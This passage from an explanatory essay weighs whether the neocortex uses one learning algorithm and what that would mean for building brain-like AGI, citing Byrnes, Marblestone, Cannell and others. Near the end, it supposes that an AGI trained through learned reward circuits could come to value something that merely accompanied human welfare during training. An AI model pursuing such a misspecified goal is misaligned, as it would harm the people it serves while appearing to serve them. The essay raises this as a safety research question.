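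They suggest that children learn physics partly by moving and seeing what changes. BabyView, a newer collection of head-camera video, includes motion measurements that could help test this. But some of infants' expectations about objects can't depend on reaching for them, since Baillargeon's youngest participants had barely begun to reach. For now, these networks show that a learner without innate knowledge of objects can pick up some simple regularities from video, but not that it could match a baby.

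### Networks in a chick's box

Researchers know only a fraction of what any child has seen, but they can record everything shown on the screens in a chick's box. Wood's laboratory has therefore extended controlled rearing to networks, for example in Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021), *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. If a network trained on a chick's visual input can recognise an object from new angles, the chick's success doesn't require innate knowledge of shapes.

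*Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) points out that machine learning systems typically need thousands to millions of labelled images, whereas chicks learn from one object seen from a few angles. This contrast overstates the difference between chicks and networks. A single object provides many images, and a chick that took in ten a second for 12 hours a day would receive about 3 million in a week. Networks such as those of Orhan and Lake also learn their features without labels. The chicks still need remarkably little variety in what they see.

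Wood's experiment on hidden objects would be a more revealing test. Four of his chicks always saw the object reappear at the other screen, but they never learned to expect it there. A video-prediction network trained on the same events should learn to predict this, because doing so would reduce its prediction error. If it did, the chicks must have a bias that the network lacks, whether in their learning algorithm or elsewhere in the brain.

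### Structure that random weights leave in place

Starting a network with random weights removes only one kind of innate structure. Researchers train many of these networks to give similar outputs for cropped or recoloured copies of the same picture. Orhan and Lake point out that this effectively increases the amount of data, and that it is unclear whether people do anything similar, although eye movements have some of the same effect as cropping. This training also builds in the assumption that an object stays the same when its colour or position in the picture changes. Evolution could supply such an assumption under Byrnes's hypothesis, so a network's success can support learning from scratch without supporting a blank slate.

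A more serious difficulty is that all of the trained networks use backpropagation. If O'Reilly is wrong that the cortex approximates it, the cortex may learn less than a network does from the same input, and may need more innate structure. But unlike these networks, children choose where to look and what to pick up, so the simulations could also underestimate what children can learn.

A network may respond as a brain does but arrive at its response differently, so researchers need to compare how the two process an image as well as how they respond to it. *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks* (Gupta and Dobs, 2025) examines pareidolia, the tendency to see faces in things like electrical sockets. Networks trained to classify objects resembled recordings of human brain activity, but only those trained on both faces and objects processed the illusory faces as people do.

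## What each answer would mean for building brain-like AGI

Engineers who wanted to copy the way the brain learns would have a much smaller job if one algorithm ran throughout the neocortex. Byrnes, Hawkins and the AI entrepreneur Jacob Cannell have all defended parts of this argument:

1. The neocortex does most of what makes human thought general.
2. It does this with one learning algorithm, or a few.
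3. That algorithm is compact enough for people to discover.
4. Engineers can therefore build brain-like AGI without reproducing thousands of specialised circuits.

### How much the cortex does alone

The neocortex handles language, planning and skills as recent as algebra, so much of the generality of human thought seems to depend on it. But it works closely with other structures. In *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (2016), Marblestone, who wrote the 2014 critique of uniformity with Marcus and Dean, lists several, including the basal ganglia for making decisions, the thalamus for routing information and the hippocampus for memory. Engineers might have to understand all of these even if the cortex turned out to be uniform.

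Hawkins has argued that a machine could have an artificial neocortex without the drives of older brain structures. Byrnes objects that a learner with no reward has nothing to aim for. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he gives the example of MuZero, a program that learns games by trial and error. If its programmers set every reward to zero, it would make random moves forever. A cortex without rewards could still learn to predict what it senses, but its goals would have to come from elsewhere.

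### One algorithm, and what kind

Cannell takes the strongest position in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), writing that "nothing is innate except for the learning and reward machinery itself". He then qualifies this by also counting a rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits as innate. His evidence includes the rewired ferrets and blind people who use visual cortex for echolocation. As with Braille, the echolocation results could reflect a stronger response to an existing input.

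Critics of Cannell's essay pointed out that different units specialise each time an artificial network is retrained from new random weights, whereas cortical areas are in much the same places in nearly everyone. Cannell replied that location could follow from connections, with V1 becoming visual because it is closest to the visual input. This is a good answer about location, but it doesn't show that every area learns the same way.

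Others make weaker claims. Hawkins and Byrnes allow for some variation between areas. Dean co-wrote *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, which gave qualified support to the idea of a single algorithm, but two years later he joined Marcus and Marblestone in questioning it.

Marblestone distinguishes three things that cortical areas might share: a way of processing signals, a learning rule, or a format for exchanging signals. In 2016 he thought a shared format was the most plausible and shared processing the least. The argument for an easier route to AGI depends only on a shared learning rule. If areas shared only a format, engineers would know how to connect the parts but would still have to design each one.

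| | How the cortex works | What engineers would need |
|---|---|---|
| Hawkins | One algorithm with some variation | The cortical algorithm |
| Cannell | One general learning algorithm | Learning and reward machinery and a rough architecture |
| Byrnes | More or less one algorithm with different settings | The algorithm and a suitable reward function |
| Marblestone | Possibly one learning rule with many training signals | The rule and the signals |
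| Marcus | Many different computations | A set of specialised building blocks |
| Zador | Inherited wiring makes rapid learning possible | Wiring rules, which they could discover or evolve |

### Whether people could find it

A trained network can be far more complicated than the procedure that trained it. For example, a network that reads digits can have hundreds of thousands of parameters, but a programmer can write a learning rule for it in one line. Byrnes concludes that it would be much easier to work out how the cortex learns than everything an adult cortex has learned. The genome's small size gives this conclusion some support.

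But an algorithm that takes up little of the genome can still be a lot of code for an engineer to write. One per cent of the human genome's capacity is about 7.6 megabytes, enough for 190,000 lines of code at 40 characters a line. A short algorithm can also be hard to find. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Marblestone says that no one knows what task the cortex is learning to do, let alone how it does it.

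Cannell is more optimistic because many learning algorithms develop cortex-like features when given suitable data, so engineers may not need the brain's exact algorithm. But he goes too far in calling this a "computational proof" that the cortex has only one learning algorithm, because we can't tell which algorithm the cortex uses from features that many algorithms produce.

Byrnes says researchers might understand the brain's learning algorithms within five years or might need a hundred. He guesses that superintelligent brain-like AGI is 5 to 25 years away, though he considers even that range very uncertain. He expects rapid progress once a prototype works. Liron Shapira's interview with him, *the man who might solve ai alignment*, lists his "bold claim" that getting from an early version of AGI to superintelligence would take 30 person-years. So little work would be enough only if the prototype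 needed little further design, so the estimate depends heavily on the third premise. Byrnes would like researchers to stop working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms until they have made much more progress on safety.

### One learner with many training signals

Marblestone now finds a shared learning algorithm plausible but thinks AI researchers have neglected training signals, where he suspects much of evolution's contribution lies. In an essay for *Asterisk*, he divides the field into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that researchers have largely mastered the first two.

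He suggests that the cortex may be a general prediction engine. A language model learns to predict the next word, whereas an area of cortex might learn to predict any part of its input from any other part. Sight, sound and touch alone allow 12 such predictions, such as sound from sight, or touch from sight and sound together. Structures outside the cortex would add specific loss functions for different areas at different ages. These might draw human babies' attention to faces and voices, or reward young beavers for picking up sticks.

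A few simple signals could lead to complex concepts. Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman in which an infant starts with a detector for one thing moving another. Hands often move things, so the detector helps the infant learn to recognise hands. If the infant also has a face detector that directs attention to the eyes, it can learn to judge where people are looking by assuming they usually look at their hands.

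Marblestone's main anatomical evidence is a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He reasons that genes need many distinct cell types to wire specific innate circuits, whereas a learning system can be built by repeating a few. The finding fits his theory, but a count of cell types doesn't show what their circuits do. Cortical areas also differ in their proportions of cell types and in those cells' gene expression, so the cortex could contain specialised circuits too.

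The theory could also help explain how humans differ from other animals. *Three Controversial Hypotheses* mostly accepts that a larger ape cortex would be enough to explain the difference. If so, engineers who got a small artificial cortex working could simply enlarge it. But the paper also mentions O'Reilly's suggestion that the critical difference may be people's motivation to learn and communicate. Marblestone leans towards a similar view, that much of the cortex's potential already existed in other mammals and that changes in social instincts made a bigger cortex more useful.

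If he is right, engineers could skip cataloguing cortical circuits but might need to catalogue training signals. A thousand such signals, each written as one 40-character line of code, would take about 40 kilobytes, or one part in 19,000 of the genome's capacity. Engineers could probably omit many of them, since a machine doesn't have to find a mate or escape predators. The signals that make people care about one another may be the most important to understand.

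### A world-model without labels

It is hard to reward a concept that a machine hasn't learned yet, because programmers don't know which units will represent it. If two machines run the same learning algorithm from different random starting weights, unit 4,017 might end up responding to friends in one machine and to wet pavements in the other. A programmer who decided before training to reward activity in that unit couldn't know what either machine would pursue. Real concepts are probably spread across many units, which makes them even harder to locate.

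Byrnes argues that a programmer who wanted a brain-like AGI to act ethically or cure Alzheimer's disease would face a problem similar to one evolution faced. The genome can't reward the idea of having many descendants by specifying which neurons represent it, because those neurons acquire their meaning through learning. Some people never form the concept.

Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this with circuits he calls Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one innate reaction. For example, an innate circuit might make a person flinch when something small and dark scuttles towards them. A Thought Assessor would use the person's learned concepts to predict the flinch. In a simplified version with two concepts, each of which is either active (1) or inactive (0), the rules could be:

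prediction = w₁ × spider + w₂ × kitchen

new w = old w + 0.5 × (flinch − prediction) × activity of that concept

| Event | Prediction | Flinch | Spider weight afterwards | Kitchen weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider in the kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen without a spider | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Spider in the kitchen | 0.75 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Kitchen without a spider | 0.375 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.19 |
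| Many more of both | – | – | About 1 | About 0 |

The circuit ends up connected to the spider concept, although nobody labelled that concept. If someone says "there's a spider on your back", the words activate the concept and the circuit predicts a flinch, even though the innate detector has detected nothing. In the interview, Marblestone presents this as an answer to the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever, who had said he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires.

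The example also shows how the method could fail. If the person had only ever been in the kitchen when there was a spider, both weights would have stayed at 0.5, and a kitchen without a spider would have produced half the full prediction. Programmers who tried to make an AGI value human welfare this way could similarly end up with an AGI that valued something else that accompanied welfare during training. Marblestone calls the theory very speculative and says neither its biology nor its algorithms are fully worked out.

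Programmers could instead wait until the AGI had learned about Alzheimer's disease and then search its world-model for the concept. Byrnes supports research on such methods but doubts they will be enough. The world-model could have millions of entries, some hard to describe, and it would keep changing as the machine learned. A company that repeatedly stopped to check might also lose to a less careful competitor. Programmers might need to understand only the entries that affect the machine's goals, but they would have to check those again whenever the machine learned something relevant.

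Learning from scratch causes this problem, so it would also arise in a cortex with many different learning algorithms. An innate concept, such as a face template, could develop in a predictable place with a ready-made connection to a reward. Engineers would likewise know where to find a concept they had built into a machine, but they could hardly build in every concept they cared about.

### If innate structure proves essential

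Engineers would find the brain harder to imitate if human thought depended on many specialised circuits, and the difficulty would grow with the number of circuits. Marblestone wrote in 2016 that even 20 or 30 fundamental algorithms would be few enough for neuroscientists to try to understand them all. Marcus and colleagues listed ten computations, a number that would not by itself be a serious obstacle. Thousands of differently wired circuits would take much longer to work out. In 2016, there were no detailed wiring maps that compared cortical areas.

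If Zador is right, engineers would have to discover the brain's wiring rules or use artificial evolution to find equivalents. It isn't clear how much this would help, because the networks with compressed genomes started with useful abilities but didn't generally learn faster. A less ambitious approach is to build in a few general assumptions. Marblestone describes a project at Astera, which employs Byrnes, based on work by the neuroscientist Doris Tsao. The project aims to reduce the training that vision systems need by assuming that objects have surfaces and can hide one another.

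Even if the brain needs its innate structure, a machine might not. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AI developers train systems to imitate what people have put on the internet instead of reproducing evolution. Simon Willison's blog quotes him calling the results "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals. According to ishankhire's *Notes on Dwarkesh-Karpathy* (2026), he contrasted them with newborn zebras, which can walk because evolution has somehow encoded the weights of their neural networks in DNA. Human writing might give a machine some of what animals inherit.

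Byrnes doubts that this route leads to AGI. In early 2026 he argued that language models were far from being able to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. He was judging the models of that time, and later ones could do better. Marblestone accepts that if large language models are enough to reach AGI, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

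### What today's networks show about the cortex

In 2015, Cannell claimed deep learning had already proved that simple architectures with universal learning were a path to AGI, "and perhaps the only viable path". *A Decade Later* (2025), published by the company he runs, presents the progress since then as validation.

General-purpose networks weaken one argument that the cortex uses many learning algorithms, which is that seeing, speaking and moving are too different to learn in the same way. Engineers have trained transformers to produce text, images, music and robot movements by changing the data and training signals, so one learning procedure can evidently support very different abilities.

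This doesn't show that the cortex uses one procedure, given the differences in learning rule and amount of data described above. Language models also learn from text that people wrote. If people needed innate structure to develop language and reasoning, a network could still acquire much of both by imitating them. Byrnes points out that humans developed language without anyone to copy, whereas language models need it in their training data.

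A better test would be to let many networks learn together without any human writing and see whether they developed a language. Success would show that a general learner can develop language without copying people, though not that the human cortex did it that way. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the networks might lack innate grammar, social drives, or an environment with enough to communicate about.
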